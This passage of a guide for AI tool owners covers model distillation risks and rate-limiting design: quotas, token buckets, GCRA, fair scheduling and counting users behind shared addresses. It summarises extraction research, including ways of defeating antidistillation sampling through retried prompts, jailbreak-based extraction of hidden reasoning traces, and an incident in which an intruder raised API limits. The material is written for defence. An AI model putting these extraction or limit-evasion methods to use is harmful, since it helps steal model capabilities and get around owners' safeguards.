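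Language models have billions of parameters, so an attacker can't copy a whole model this way. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini and colleagues showed that someone with only API access could still recover part of one. Many companies have since restricted access to token probabilities because of the extraction risk.

Distillation doesn't require recovering the original model's parameters, because the new model (the student) only has to answer like the original (the teacher).

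A student model should improve as it trains on more answers, but each additional thousand should help less than the last because the student has already trained on most kinds of question. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), an issue brief from an industry body of leading AI developers, supports the first expectation, attributing the student's abilities partly to the number of answers the extractor obtains and partly to the computing power available for training. If this learning curve were known, an owner could find the number of answers that makes a useful copy and set the quota below it.

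### What the query-budget experiments found

The measured curves are much less orderly. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared extraction methods under matched conditions, with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 as the teacher and an 8-billion-parameter model from the same family as the student. Most of the queries were real users' requests to chatbots, and the rest came from public sets on subjects such as mathematics and science. For four of the methods, the team trained separate students with 100, 1,000 and 10,000 queries and gave each the same six tests. The table shows their average accuracy.

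| Method | What the student learns from | 100 queries | 1,000 queries | 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | The teacher's full answers | 60.7% | 61.1% | 60.5% |
| SODA | The same, then comparisons with its own answers | 60.9% | 61.1% | 61.4% |
| QEDKS | Full answers to questions the method generates | 59.9% | 59.1% | 57.7% |
| Model Leeching | Only the final answer, cut out of the response | 61.7% | 61.1% | 56.3% |

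Using a hundred times as many queries raised SODA's accuracy by 0.6 points, barely changed SeqKD's, and made the other two students less accurate. It didn't make the students more similar to the teacher. SeqKD's similarity score fell from 0.34 to 0.14 and QEDKS's stayed at 0.35, on a scale where identical texts score 1 and unrelated texts score about 0.

Despite these results, 10,000 answers may be worth more than 100. The student was already a finished assistant before it saw the teacher's answers, so it may have had little left to learn on these tests. The team also didn't adjust its main training settings for each budget, and something seems to have gone wrong at the largest one. In answers from the SeqKD student, the share of repeated four-word sequences rose from 12 to 46 percent. A competitor who noticed that would change the settings and train again without sending the teacher more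 queries.

The choice of questions mattered more than their number. QEDKS starts from a few seed questions and asks follow-ups based on the teacher's answers, while SeqKD works through a fixed list. With a different pair of models and 1,000 queries per method, the QEDKS student averaged 63.3 percent and the SeqKD student 57.6 percent. SeqKD did better with the Llama models, so an owner can't assume that one method will always be the greater threat.

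These experiments are hard to use for setting a quota. An account limited to 50 queries a day can make 1,000 in 20 days, but the experiments give no reason to regard 1,000 as either safe or dangerous. They also stop at 10,000 queries, far fewer than in the "industrial-scale" campaigns that AI companies describe. Anyone who claims that a particular quota prevents distillation should have to demonstrate this for the specific model and skill.

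### Queries, prompts and features

A query budget alone is too crude a description of an extractor. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) adds a data budget, which is the number of different prompts the extractor has, and an interface profile, which covers what users can send, what the provider does to the output before releasing it, and what the provider returns.

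An extractor can send the same prompt more than once, so the number of queries (the query budget) can exceed the number of distinct prompts (the data budget). Good prompts take effort to write, particularly ones that draw out a specific skill, while repeating a prompt costs only the price of a call. Quotas limit the query budget but don't affect how many prompts an extractor has prepared.

Libon and colleagues demonstrate the difference on a defence called antidistillation sampling, which alters the teacher's choice of words so that the text becomes poor training material while the answers stay mostly correct. In the original evaluation, the student lost about 40 percent of its accuracy and the teacher about 20 percent, but the simulated extractor asked each question only once and trained on whatever came back.

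Libon and colleagues held the number of school mathematics problems at 5,231 and increased the number of queries from 5,231 to four times as many. The extractor used the extra queries to retry problems that had been answered wrongly, and cleaned the collected text before training. The student model's accuracy rose steadily with the number of queries. For the three mildest of the five strengths tested, about 10,500 queries were enough to undo almost all of the damage. At the assistant's prices, the extra 5,231 queries would cost $105.

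Without the defence, repeating a prompt made almost no difference. An extractor who already has a good answer to every prompt gains little from a second one and needs new prompts. The rising curve therefore measures how many queries it takes to get around this defence, and gives little information about how an ordinary student model improves with more training data.

Liu, Zhao and colleagues tested the same defence against three extraction methods and got similarly mixed results. It lowered the QEDKS student's accuracy by 3.5 points and the SeqKD student's by 0.8, but the SODA student's accuracy was 0.6 points higher.

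Degrading the answers also means legitimate users need more queries. If a tool answers correctly 70 percent of the time, and each try is independent, a user needs 1.4 tries on average to get a correct answer. The owner has to raise the quota to leave that user no worse off, which gives the extractor more queries too. Libon and colleagues call this allowance the matched-utility budget. In their tests, it was enough for near-complete recovery at the defence's higher strengths, which harm ordinary users most.

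Some APIs let users write the first words of the model's answer, which helps developers who need answers in a fixed format. Allowing this raised the student's accuracy by about five points at every query budget. DeepSeek's API offers the feature, and Anthropic dropped it starting with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An owner who doesn't need it can turn it off without lowering anyone's quota.

The two budgets and the interface profile are easy to write down for a particular tool. The assistant allows each account 50 queries a day, or 1,500 a month. A language model can easily write thousands of questions about its subject. Its interface can be limited to text input and output, without token probabilities or control over how the answer begins. Any claim that a defence works should include the same three facts, so the owner can tell whether it applies to the tool.

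### What each answer reveals

The reasoning behind an answer is often the most valuable part of it. Many current models write out intermediate steps before they reply, and a record of those steps is called a reasoning trace. A student model that sees the trace can learn the method from it instead of having to work it out from the final answer alone. The Frontier Model Forum lists the use of such traces among the most urgent forms of distillation.

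In *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, the mathematics scores fit this explanation. At 1,000 queries, the student trained on final answers alone got 77.5 percent of school mathematics problems right. The QEDKS student, trained on full responses with the same basic training settings, got 84.1 percent. On a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, the final-answers student did better, scoring 63.4 percent to the QEDKS student's 58.5. The two methods also use different questions, so the type of response may not be the only cause of these differences, but explanations would plausibly help more with multi-step problems than with recall.

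OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November 2026, argues for protecting exact reasoning traces on safety grounds, since copied skills can include hacking. The company tested the effect of traces more directly by training students on coding and defensive security work, some with the teacher's exact traces and some with summaries. The students with exact traces did better, even after some reinforcement learning (further training by trial and error), O'Shei (2026) reports in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*. He gives no figure for the gap, so an owner can't tell from this result how many summarized answers are worth one full trace.

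Several companies had already stopped showing full traces. OpenAI and Anthropic return summaries for at least some of their models. The AI newsletter Interconnects suggests that fear of distillation is also the likely reason Google stopped showing Gemini's traces. According to the newsletter, OpenAI accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of extracting hidden traces from OpenAI's models through the API by jailbreaking them, or using prompts that get around their restrictions.

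Hiding the traces therefore helps only if they stay hidden. According to O'Shei, attempts to extract protected reasoning in OpenAI's internal tests succeeded 54 percent of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 percent of the time against its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. If every try had the same independent chance of success, the repeated-tries formula would give an extractor a 79 percent chance of getting a trace from the older model within two tries, and no quota could help. Against the newer model, an extractor would need 347 tries for an even chance at a single trace, which is a week's quota at 50 a day. Real attempts aren't independent, and some prompts will work much better than others. Still, a quota can become a serious obstacle once a model rarely leaks.

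Hiding the full reasoning trace also has a downside for legitimate users. O'Shei objects that users pay for the reasoning tokens and need to see them when a model works through a long task alone, because the trace often gives the first sign that the model is going wrong. He would rather see the trace than have the protection that hiding it provides. A summary is probably enough for the assistant, which answers one question at a time from documents that it can cite. Someone running an agent that can delete files has a much stronger case for seeing the full trace.

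### How much distillation helps rival models

AI companies and policy analysts disagree about how much distillation has contributed to the progress of rival models, especially Chinese ones. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes three campaigns, attributes each to a particular lab, and says that rivals' advances "depend in significant part on capabilities extracted from American models". The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, similarly argues that distillation helps Chinese developers stay close behind the American leaders, and it expects the copied abilities to include hacking (CNAS, 2026).

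TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* quotes Erik Cambria, a professor of artificial intelligence at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, who says that the line between legitimate use and exploitation "is often blurry". Distillation is standard practice across the industry, including at American labs. Austin Horng-En Wang, a political scientist at RAND, notes that the accusations coincided with a debate over exports of advanced chips to China. He says one possible motive was to build a case against letting Chinese companies acquire more of them. Anthropic itself argues that large-scale extraction requires advanced chips and that the campaigns therefore strengthen the case for export controls.

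Neither Cambria's point nor Wang's shows that the contribution is small. A common practice can still transfer a great deal, and an accuser with a motive can be right. But the accusers' evidence is also incomplete, because a company can count the answers that left its service but can't see what the recipient did with them or how good the rival model would have been without them. Training the same model with and without the extracted answers would test this directly, but only the accused labs could do that.

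Published experiments on distillation have mixed results. Libon and colleagues note that students of strong reasoning models can do well in mathematics and coding at a fraction of the usual training cost, which shows that distillation can work when traces are available. But the flat curves in the query-budget experiments show that collecting more answers can bring no improvement. A lab that has chips, skilled staff and its own training data will probably gain most from answers that target its weaknesses, so the number of answers it collected would be a poor guide to how much it gained.

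The same uncertainty affects claims about defences. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cites early evidence that new methods cut the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99 percent. In Liu, Zhao and colleagues' experiments, cutting the number of answers from 10,000 to 100, also a 99 percent reduction, made almost no difference to two kinds of student model and improved the other two. Real campaigns are larger and aim at harder skills, so a cut of that size may hurt them far more. To know how much, Anthropic would have to test student models trained on the data that distillers still get.

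## Choosing what to count and how to count it

The assistant's caps so far have been 10 questions a minute or 50 a day. Questions are easy to count, but one can cost more than twenty times as much as another, and a question can draw on three new documents or none. An owner has to choose a unit that matches the loss they want to limit, then a way of counting it that users can't avoid.

### What each unit limits

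| Unit | What it limits best | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | Floods of questions, and repeated tries for a memorized passage | A few very long or costly requests |
| Text tokens read and written | Processing work, and the amount of text a distiller can collect | Short answers that each draw on new documents |
| Money | The owner's bill | Cheap questions that copy the collection |
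| Simultaneous requests | One user crowding out the others | Steady use, one request after another |
| Distinct documents returned | Copying of a document collection | Costly questions about the same few documents |

Suppose the supplier's model can read up to 200,000 tokens at once. A visitor pastes in a text of that length and asks for a 5,000-token answer. Reading costs $0.40 and writing costs $0.05, so the request costs $0.45 instead of $0.02. Fifty such requests a day stay within the quota but cost the owner $22.50 instead of $1.

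Limiting the length of questions and answers caps the cost of each request. If the assistant rejects questions longer than 500 tokens and stops every answer at 1,500, a request can't cost much more than 2.6 cents. For a simple tool with such limits, counting requests is nearly as good as tracking spending.

A single request can also contain several questions. OpenAI advises developers who reach its request limit to put several tasks into each request, and a distiller can do the same. Combining questions helps less against a retrieval tool that runs one search per message, because ten questions in one message still return only three documents.

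Text tokens track the cost more closely if the owner weights them. The assistant's supplier charges five times as much for output as for input, so each output token should count as five. An ordinary question then uses 5,000 + 5 × 1,000 = 10,000 weighted tokens. AWS's *How tokens are counted in Amazon Bedrock* describes the same approach for Amazon's model-rental service, which counts each output token from a Claude model as 5, 10 or 15, depending on the version.

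Even weighted tokens only approximate the work a request takes. *Token Management in Multi-Tenant AI Inference Platforms* (Cunningham, 2026) points out that requests can differ by an order of magnitude in processor time and memory, depending on their length and the model. This matters to owners who run their own hardware, but those who pay a provider by the token can ignore it. For them, a spending cap is simpler than a token cap if the tool uses several models or paid searches.

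A cap on simultaneous requests protects availability. The assistant can work on 20 answers at once, so a limit of two requests per user at a time stops anyone from taking more than a tenth of its capacity. But a script that sends a new question whenever an answer finishes could still get 43,200 answers a day, at four seconds per answer.

Only the number of distinct documents measures the copying of a collection directly. The software knows which documents it retrieved for each answer, so it can keep a list for each user. For a collection of 1,000 documents, a list with one bit per document takes 125 bytes. A cap of 100 distinct documents a month would limit an account to 10 percent of that collection each month. A student who asks 200 questions about pensions might draw on the same 30 documents and never reach the cap, while an extractor could reach it by the 34th question. A researcher surveying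 the whole collection would also reach it quickly and would need an exception. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google don't list this unit among their API limits, so the owner would have to build the count into the retrieval software.

### Charging for an answer before its length is known

A tool that counts text tokens or money has to admit or refuse a request before it knows how long the answer will be. The usual solution is to reserve an estimate and settle the difference afterwards:

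1. The software counts the input and adds the longest answer that the request allows, a setting many APIs call max_tokens.
2. If the total exceeds what is left of the user's quota, the software refuses the request. Otherwise it deducts the total immediately, so that the user's other requests can't spend the same allowance.
3. When the answer is complete, the software counts the actual output and returns what the user didn't need.

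Microsoft's *Foundation Model APIs limits and quotas* gives an example from Databricks, a data platform on Microsoft's cloud. A request reserves 500 output tokens, the model generates 350, and the user gets the unused 150 back. If the assistant capped answers at 1,500 tokens, it would reserve 2.5 cents per question and return half a cent after a typical answer.

Reserving too many tokens blocks legitimate requests. In one of AWS's examples, a request has 4,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens that count as five each, so it ultimately uses 9,000 tokens of the quota. With max_tokens set to 32,000, the service reserves 36,000 at the start. An account with a quota of 100,000 tokens a minute could start only two such requests at once, although the quota would cover the final usage of eleven. If a developer doesn't set max_tokens, the service bases the reservation on the model's maximum, which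 AWS says can be 64,000.

Reserving too little lets users exceed the quota. In another of AWS's examples, max_tokens is 1,250 and the service reserves 5,250 tokens, but the final charge is still 9,000. The reservation is too small because it leaves out the fivefold weight. Nineteen such requests could start together within a quota of 100,000 tokens and use 171,000. Owners who build their own counter should weight the reservation too, which would make it 10,250 here.

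Some providers don't reserve output in this way. Anthropic estimates the input at the start of a request, corrects the estimate during the request, and counts output as the model writes it, according to its *Rate limits*. A high max_tokens then reserves no quota, but a user could start several long answers before their output is counted. One Bedrock endpoint stops an answer partway if the output quota runs out, according to AWS's *Quotas for the bedrock-mantle endpoint*. Visitors who get half an answer will probably ask again, so reserving output is the better choice for a small public tool.

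### Four ways to count

A fixed window needs one counter per user. The software adds one for each request it admits, refuses requests once the counter reaches the limit, and resets the counter at set times, such as the start of each minute. This lets a user exceed the limit around a reset. With a limit of 10 a minute, a user can send 10 requests at 12:00:59 and 10 more at 12:01:00, which is twice the limit in about a second.

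A quota of 50 questions a day that resets at midnight lets a user ask 50 questions just before midnight and 50 more just after. Google resets its daily request quotas for the Gemini API at midnight Pacific time. A burst of 100 questions can overload a server, but it hardly affects slow extraction, because the user still gets only 1,500 questions in 30 calendar days.

A sliding window always covers the most recent period, such as the last 60 seconds. To enforce a limit of 10 requests per 60 seconds, the software stores the time of each request it admits, deletes times more than 60 seconds old, and admits a new request only if fewer than 10 times remain. No 60-second period can then contain more than 10 admitted requests. *HiveMind* (2026) describes a scheduler that counts requests this way for AI agents sharing an API. When the limit is reached, the scheduler makes new requests wait until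 the oldest entry expires.

Storing the time of every request takes a lot of memory when windows are long. With a one-day window, if 100,000 users each make 1,000 requests a day, the software has to keep 100 million entries. A version that uses less memory stores only the totals for the current and previous minute, and assumes that the previous minute's requests were evenly spread. Fifteen seconds into a minute, three-quarters of the previous minute is still within the last 60 seconds. If the user sent eight requests in the previous minute and three in this one, the estimate is 3 + 0.75 × 8 = 9, so with a limit of 10 requests a minute, the software admits one more.

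A token bucket gives each user an allowance of requests that refills steadily. Its "tokens" are permits to make requests, not text tokens. Each user's bucket holds at most C permits and gains r permits per unit of time. A request takes one permit, or more if the owner weights requests by the resources they use, and the software rejects the request if the bucket holds too few.

```
# A new user's bucket starts with level = C and time = now.

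function check(bucket, cost, now):
    refill = r * (now - bucket.time)
    bucket.level = min(C, bucket.level + refill)
    bucket.time = now

    if bucket.level >= cost:
        bucket.level = bucket.level - cost
        return ADMIT

    return REFUSE, wait = (cost - bucket.level) / r
```

A bucket that holds up to C permits and refills at rate r can admit at most C + rT requests in a time T, because it starts with at most C permits, gains at most rT more, and each request uses one. With C = 10 and r = 20 an hour, a user can make at most 10 + 20 × 24 = 490 requests in a day and 14,410 in 30 days. An owner who thinks of this setting as "20 an hour" could easily overlook how much it allows over longer periods.

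By the same formula, a bucket with C = 50 and r = 50 a day can admit 100 requests in its first 24 hours. To admit no more than 50 in any 24 hours, the owner could set C to 10 and r to 40 a day.

Anthropic uses token buckets and warns that it may enforce a limit of 60 requests per minute as one request per second. A short burst can then fail even if the user sends far fewer than 60 requests that minute.

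The generic cell rate algorithm (GCRA), which comes from telecommunications, makes the same decisions as a token bucket with one stored time per user. That time is when the user's next request would be due if they sent requests at a perfectly steady rate. Each request that the software admits moves the due time later by one interval, 1/r. The software admits requests that arrive early, but only up to a tolerance of (C − 1)/r:

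1. If the request arrives before the due time minus the tolerance, refuse it and leave the due time unchanged.
2. Otherwise, admit it. Set the new due time to the old due time or the current time, whichever is later, plus one interval.

With C = 10 and r = 20 an hour, the interval is 3 minutes and the tolerance is 27 minutes. If a user who has been idle sends a burst of requests at 12:00, the first moves the due time to 12:03 and the tenth moves it to 12:30. The eleventh is 30 minutes early, which exceeds the tolerance, so the software refuses it until 12:03. A bucket would do the same, because it would be empty after ten requests and gain its next permit three minutes later.

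The table compares the four methods at a nominal limit of 10 requests a minute. For the bucket and the GCRA, C is 10 and r is 10 a minute.

| Method | Stored for each user | Most requests in any 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed window | A count and the window's start | 20 |
| Sliding window | Up to 10 times | 10 |
| Token bucket | A level and a time | 20 |
| GCRA | One time | 20 |

For most public tools, the choice among these methods matters less than the length of the window.

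### Combining short and long windows

A per-minute limit stops one account from flooding the servers but does little against slow extraction, and a daily quota only delays it. At 50 questions a day, copying half of the assistant's documents would take about two weeks, as estimated earlier. Because daily and monthly quotas renew, an extractor's total keeps growing, and 50 questions a day becomes 18,250 a year. Only a lifetime quota caps an account's total. A lifetime quota on questions would eventually lock out loyal users, so it is better to count distinct documents.

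A long window isn't enough on its own, because a user can use the whole quota at once. *RateLimit header fields for HTTP*, a draft internet standard (Polli, Martínez Ruiz and Miller, 2026), recommends adding a short window to every long one. It gives the example of a quota of 10,000 units per 1,000 seconds, which averages 10 a second, but which a program could try to use up in ten seconds.

The main AI providers all combine several windows. The table shows the limits in Anthropic's and OpenAI's documentation as of December 2026 and in Google's as of July.

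| Provider | Minutes | Day | Spending cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Requests, input tokens and output tokens per minute | None listed | $500, $1,000 or $200,000 a month on the standard tiers |
| OpenAI | Requests and tokens per minute | Requests and tokens | An approved monthly limit for each organization |
| Google (Gemini API) | Requests and input tokens per minute; on paid tiers, $10 or $200 of spending per 10 minutes | Requests | From $250 to $100,000 or more, depending on the tier |

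Some limits apply only to certain models or accounts, and a request has to pass every limit that applies to it. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI systems in use, notes that OpenAI refuses a request as soon as it exceeds any one limit.

Anthropic and OpenAI also limit how quickly use can grow. Anthropic lets an account exceed its recent peak by only a fixed amount each minute. OpenAI suggests that developers who have reached a million input tokens a minute increase their use by no more than 50 percent every 15 minutes. These limits protect capacity from sudden surges but would not affect someone who extracts data slowly.

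The providers' numbers are a poor guide for a free public tool, because providers want customers to buy large volumes. On Anthropic's lowest standard tier, an organization can generate 100,000 output tokens a minute with Claude Fable 5.2. That is enough for 10,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each in 100 minutes, as many as in the largest distillation experiment described earlier. Those answers would also fit within the $500 spending cap if each cost no more than five cents.

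The supplier's limits apply to a customer's whole organization or project, so they can cap the assistant's total bill but don't distinguish between visitors. OpenAI tells developers to set their own daily, weekly or monthly limits for each user, with a hard cap or a manual review for those who exceed them. To do this, the owner has to decide what counts as one user.

### Enforcement faults

A correct algorithm can still fail if the tool runs on several servers. If four servers each keep their own counter and a user's requests are spread evenly across them, the user can make 200 requests a day on a quota of 50. The servers need a shared counter, usually in an in-memory database such as Redis. In Cunningham's design, a separate service intercepts every request and checks Redis for the customer's number of requests in progress and remaining token budget before passing the request on. The lookup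 typically takes a few milliseconds, too little to notice when an answer takes four seconds.

Shared counters can also have race conditions, in which the result depends on the order of nearly simultaneous events. Suppose a user who has asked 49 of 50 allowed questions sends 20 more at once. If every server reads 49 before any of them writes the new total, they admit all 20. To prevent this, the database must check and update the counter in an atomic operation, a single step that no other request can interrupt. The token bucket code above must also check and update the bucket atomically, and it should take the time from the database because the servers' clocks may differ.

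The owner also has to decide what happens when the counter fails. Admitting everyone keeps the tool available but lets an attacker remove all limits by overloading the counter, while refusing everyone turns a small fault into an outage. For the assistant, refusing is safer if the documents are private. If they are public, each of the four servers could fall back on its own limit of 12 questions per user a day, which keeps each user's daily total to at most 48. A spending cap at the supplier limits the damage if the fallback fails too.

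Reservations need an expiry time, because a server that crashes halfway through an answer never replaces the reserved amount with the actual usage, and the user loses that part of the quota until the window resets. Counting only completed answers creates the opposite problem, since a script can read almost all of an answer as it arrives, disconnect before the end, and use none of its quota. OpenAI counts unsuccessful requests towards its per-minute limit.

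Whether a cached answer should count depends on what the limit is for. Reusing a stored answer to a common question costs almost nothing, so it needn't count towards a limit on spending. Anthropic similarly excludes cached input from its input-token limits for most purposes. A customer with a limit of 2 million tokens a minute can therefore process 10 million if 80 percent of the input comes from the cache. But a cached answer reveals as much as a new one, so it should count towards any limit on copying. Owners often put the cache in front of the rate limiter to save work, so requests answered from the cache never reach the limiter.

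A tool's web page and API may count use separately, and an old version of the API may not count it at all. A batch service, an MCP server, or a search box that returns passages without calling the model can have the same gaps. Providers sometimes separate routes on purpose, as Anthropic does by giving batch jobs their own limits. But an owner who wants to limit copying has to add up use across all routes. If the limit is 50 questions, a simple test is to send 51 from one account, split between the routes, and check that the last one fails.

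The limit settings also need protection, because anyone who can raise their own quota doesn't need to get around it. OWASP's references on unbounded consumption include a security incident at Sourcegraph, a code-search company, that involved manipulation of API limits.

### Status codes and headers

Every response on the web carries a three-digit status code. Code 429, "Too Many Requests", means the user has exceeded a limit. Code 503 means the service can't currently handle the request, whoever sent it. OpenAI uses 429 when a customer's traffic grows too quickly and 503 when the model is overloaded. The distinction helps developers because they can fix only the first problem by sending less.

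Either response can include a Retry-After header with the number of seconds to wait. The token bucket code already calculates this number when it refuses a request. For a fixed daily quota that runs out nine hours before midnight, the number would be 32,400. OpenAI recommends that programs treat the number as a minimum and add a small random delay, so that they don't all retry at the same time. If the header is missing, a program should wait longer after each failure and eventually give up.

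Waiting briefly doesn't resolve every 429 error. When a customer reaches the monthly spending cap, Anthropic returns a 429 without a Retry-After header, and retries fail until the next month unless the customer gets a higher limit. A tool's owner should state in the error message which limit the user has reached and when it resets, or a developer may leave a script retrying for weeks.

Retry-After helps only after a refusal. Many sites also report the remaining quota in headers with names such as X-RateLimit-Remaining, but they don't agree on the format. The IETF, the Internet Engineering Task Force, which is responsible for the draft standard by Polli and colleagues, lists sites that give times in seconds, in milliseconds, or as dates. The draft would replace these with two headers. For the assistant, they might look like this:

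```
RateLimit-Policy: "burst";q=10;w=60, "daily";q=50;w=86400
RateLimit: "daily";r=12;t=32400
```

The first line gives the two limits, 10 requests per 60 seconds and 50 per 86,400 seconds (a day). The second line shows that the user has 12 requests left for the next 32,400 seconds (nine hours). Polli and colleagues define quota units for requests, bytes of content and simultaneous requests, but not for text tokens or money. They also specify that Retry-After takes precedence over these headers if a response has both, that programs should ignore these headers on cached responses, and that having quota left doesn't guarantee that the server will answer a request.

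The draft has progressed slowly. An IETF working group adopted it in December 2020, and the IETF's record shows that it expired in 2023 and again in 2025 before the authors renewed it. In a January 2026 review, *draft-ietf-httpapi-ratelimit-headers-10 early Httpdir review*, Lucas Pardue wrote that the design "seems sound" but marked the document "Not Ready", mainly because of many small problems. Version 11 followed in May, with an expiry date of 24 November 2026. It still has slips, such as an example that labels code 429 "Bad Request", the name of code 400. Owners can send the new headers, but they should also document their limits in words and rely on 429 and Retry-After for programs.

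### Hard caps and fair scheduling

A hard cap refuses requests over the limit even when the servers are idle. Fair scheduling instead divides capacity among the users who want it at that moment, and lets them use whatever others leave unused.

*Fairness in Serving Large Language Models* (Sheng, Cao and colleagues, 2024) adapted this idea from computer networks. Its Virtual Token Counter (VTC) keeps a running total of each client's weighted tokens. When the model has room for another request, the scheduler admits the oldest waiting request from the client with the lowest total. It adds input tokens to the total immediately and output tokens as the model generates them, so it doesn't need to know an answer's length in advance. When a client returns after a break, the scheduler raises their total to match the lowest among the waiting clients. Otherwise, a client who had been away for a week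 could monopolize the service until their total caught up.

Sheng and colleagues prove that the difference in service between two clients stays below a fixed bound for as long as both have requests waiting. They tested VTC on 10 minutes of traffic based on records from a public chatbot site, with 27 clients and 210 requests a minute. The table compares VTC with first-come-first-served scheduling and with caps on each client's requests. The last column shows the largest difference in service between clients on the team's measure, so lower is fairer.

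| Method | Text tokens per second | Largest difference in service |
|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 777 | 760 |
| VTC | 779 | 368 |
| Cap of 5 requests a minute | 340 | 144 |
| Cap of 20 requests a minute | 694 | 447 |
| Cap of 30 requests a minute | 747 | 694 |

The strictest cap was the fairest but wasted more than half of the capacity. The loosest cap wasted little but was barely fairer than no cap. VTC used all the capacity and was fairer than the two looser caps.

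Later schedulers improve on VTC. *Locality-aware Fair Scheduling in LLM Serving* (2025) accounts for work that the server can reuse when requests begin with the same text, and processed up to 2.87 times as much as VTC. *Equinox* (2025) argues that equal token counts don't amount to equal treatment, because many short requests and a few long ones can have the same total. It keeps one counter for the user's experience and another for the resources used. Cunningham combines scheduling with admission limits and gives higher priority to customers who recently received less than their share. In an overload test, the 99th-percentile latency for protected requests was below 1.2 seconds with admission control and more than 19 seconds without it.

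AI agents make fairness harder to measure, because one task can involve hundreds of requests and a small delay to each adds up. In *Towards Fair Resource Sharing in Agentic LLM Serving*, Lee, Hu and colleagues (2026) therefore compare how long the model's work on a whole task takes on a shared system with how long it would take alone. If work that would take 10 minutes alone takes 30, its slowdown is 3. They then adjust for the number of other tasks, since a slowdown of 3 is fair when three tasks share one server equally. Their scheduler, Duru, prioritizes the tasks that have fallen furthest behind. It reduced the adjusted slowdown of the worst-affected tasks by an average of 44.4 percent, while processing 91.8 to 127.4 percent as much as the best existing system.

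None of these schedulers caps one user's total. VTC reorders requests but doesn't refuse any that fit, so an extractor who works at night, when nobody else is waiting, gets all of the assistant's capacity. Even if nine other users were always active, the extractor's tenth would give 43,200 answers a day.

Fair scheduling is also based on the assumption that unused capacity goes to waste. It does when the owner has bought or rented processors, but the assistant's owner pays by the token and saves money whenever the tool is idle. This owner can limit simultaneous requests to keep the tool responsive. An owner who has bought or rented processors has more reason to use a fair scheduler, but still needs a long-term quota if the documents are private.

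## Deciding whose use to count

A quota of 50 questions a day has to apply to something, such as an address, an account or a person. The assistant's software can't observe people, so it has to rely on what arrives with each request, which is always a network address and sometimes a cookie, a login or an API key. Whichever of these the owner counts, anyone who can get a second one for free also gets a second quota.

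### What a second quota costs

| What the owner counts | What an abuser needs for one more | What it costs an honest visitor |
|---|---|---|
| Network address | Another connection, or a little proxy traffic | No effort, but strangers may use up the quota |
| Browser session | A cleared cookie | Nothing |
| Account | An email address, sometimes a phone number | A minute to sign up, and a record of their questions |
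| API key | Nothing, if one account can create several | Some technical skill, and care to keep the key secret |
| Payment method | Another card | A card, which some people don't have |
| Organization | A registered company or a convincing application | A quota shared with colleagues, and none for individuals |
| Verified identity | Another person's documents | An identity document, and the loss of anonymity |

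An identifier that is hard to obtain in large numbers is usually also hard for an ordinary user to provide. A free public tool can't ask much of its users, so its owner will normally combine several weak identifiers. For example, the owner might limit each account to 50 requests a day and each IP address to 500.

Browser sessions are the weakest basis for counting use. A website recognizes a returning browser by its cookie, a small piece of data that the browser stores and sends back. A script can delete the cookie after each request and look like a new visitor every time. Session limits still help to separate honest users who share an IP address, as long as the owner also caps the number of new sessions an address can start.

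An API key is a long secret string that a program sends with each request. The owner should count use across all of an account's keys, or a user with ten keys will have ten quotas. A key shows only which account is responsible, and someone else may be using the key.

In July 2023, an engineer at Sourcegraph, a code-search company, accidentally published code containing a working credential with administrator rights. In late August, an outsider used it to make their own account an administrator, then built a proxy app that let other people reach the language model behind Sourcegraph's service. Those people signed up for free accounts, and the intruder raised their limits. Sourcegraph noticed a spike in use, revoked the access and temporarily cut the limits of all its free users.

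The intruder could change the limits, so a better way of counting wouldn't have helped. Credentials that can raise a limit need stricter protection than the keys subject to it: short lifetimes, no access from the public API, and an alert whenever someone changes a quota. A thief with an ordinary key does less damage because they get only one user's allowance, though they may leave none for the real user.

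### Addresses that many people share

Counting use by network address requires no sign-up, but it works less well when many households share an address. IPv4, the older and still common kind of internet address, allows only 4.3 billion addresses, and the regional registries that hand them out had exhausted their free pools by the early 2010s. Many internet providers therefore use carrier-grade network address translation (CGNAT), in which equipment inside the provider's network puts hundreds or thousands of subscribers behind one public address. Subscribers don't choose this and usually don't know about it.

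Suppose 1,000 subscribers share an address, and on a given day 20 of them want to ask the assistant ten questions each. If the quota is 50 questions a day per address, the first five people use it all and the other 15 get an error on their first question.

Giotsas and Fayed, in *One IP address, many users*, measured how often this kind of sharing leads to limits. They work at Cloudflare, a company that filters and speeds up traffic for a large number of websites, and they first had to find out which addresses were shared, since nothing in a web request reveals it. They collected examples from public sources:

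- Over 9,000 volunteer-hosted measurement devices traced the route from their own connection to its public address. An extra layer of private addresses along the way points to CGNAT.
- Some providers put terms such as "cgnat" in the public names of their addresses.
- Public directories list many addresses of VPNs (services that route a customer's traffic through their own servers) and proxies. The team also subscribed to several VPNs and noted which addresses they were given.

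This produced more than 200,000 CGNAT addresses, 180,000 VPN and proxy addresses, and close to 900,000 addresses each used by a single subscriber. Using a 1 percent sample of Cloudflare's traffic records, Giotsas and Fayed trained a classifier to distinguish the three groups. It relied mainly on how varied the traffic from an address was. A thousand people sharing an address use many kinds of browser and visit many unrelated sites, whereas one busy scanner sends many similar requests. The classifier was 98 percent accurate on blocks of addresses that were not in its training data.

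They then compared how websites treated the addresses. Cloudflare scores every request on how likely it is to come from a bot, and the median share of bot requests was almost the same for CGNAT addresses (4.8 percent) and the others (4.7 percent). The mean was lower for CGNAT addresses, at 7 percent against 13.1 percent, because some unshared addresses send only bot traffic. Yet Cloudflare's customers rate-limited the CGNAT addresses three times as often.

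Giotsas and Fayed think the likely reason is that more people use each address, so legitimate traffic is more likely to trip a rule. That fits the numbers, since an address with many users will hit a fixed cap more often even if none of them abuse the service. The threefold figure describes addresses, though, and Giotsas and Fayed don't estimate how many people lost access or for how long. The accuracy figure also depends on the examples in the test, and a provider that uses CGNAT without leaving any public sign of it may be harder to recognize.

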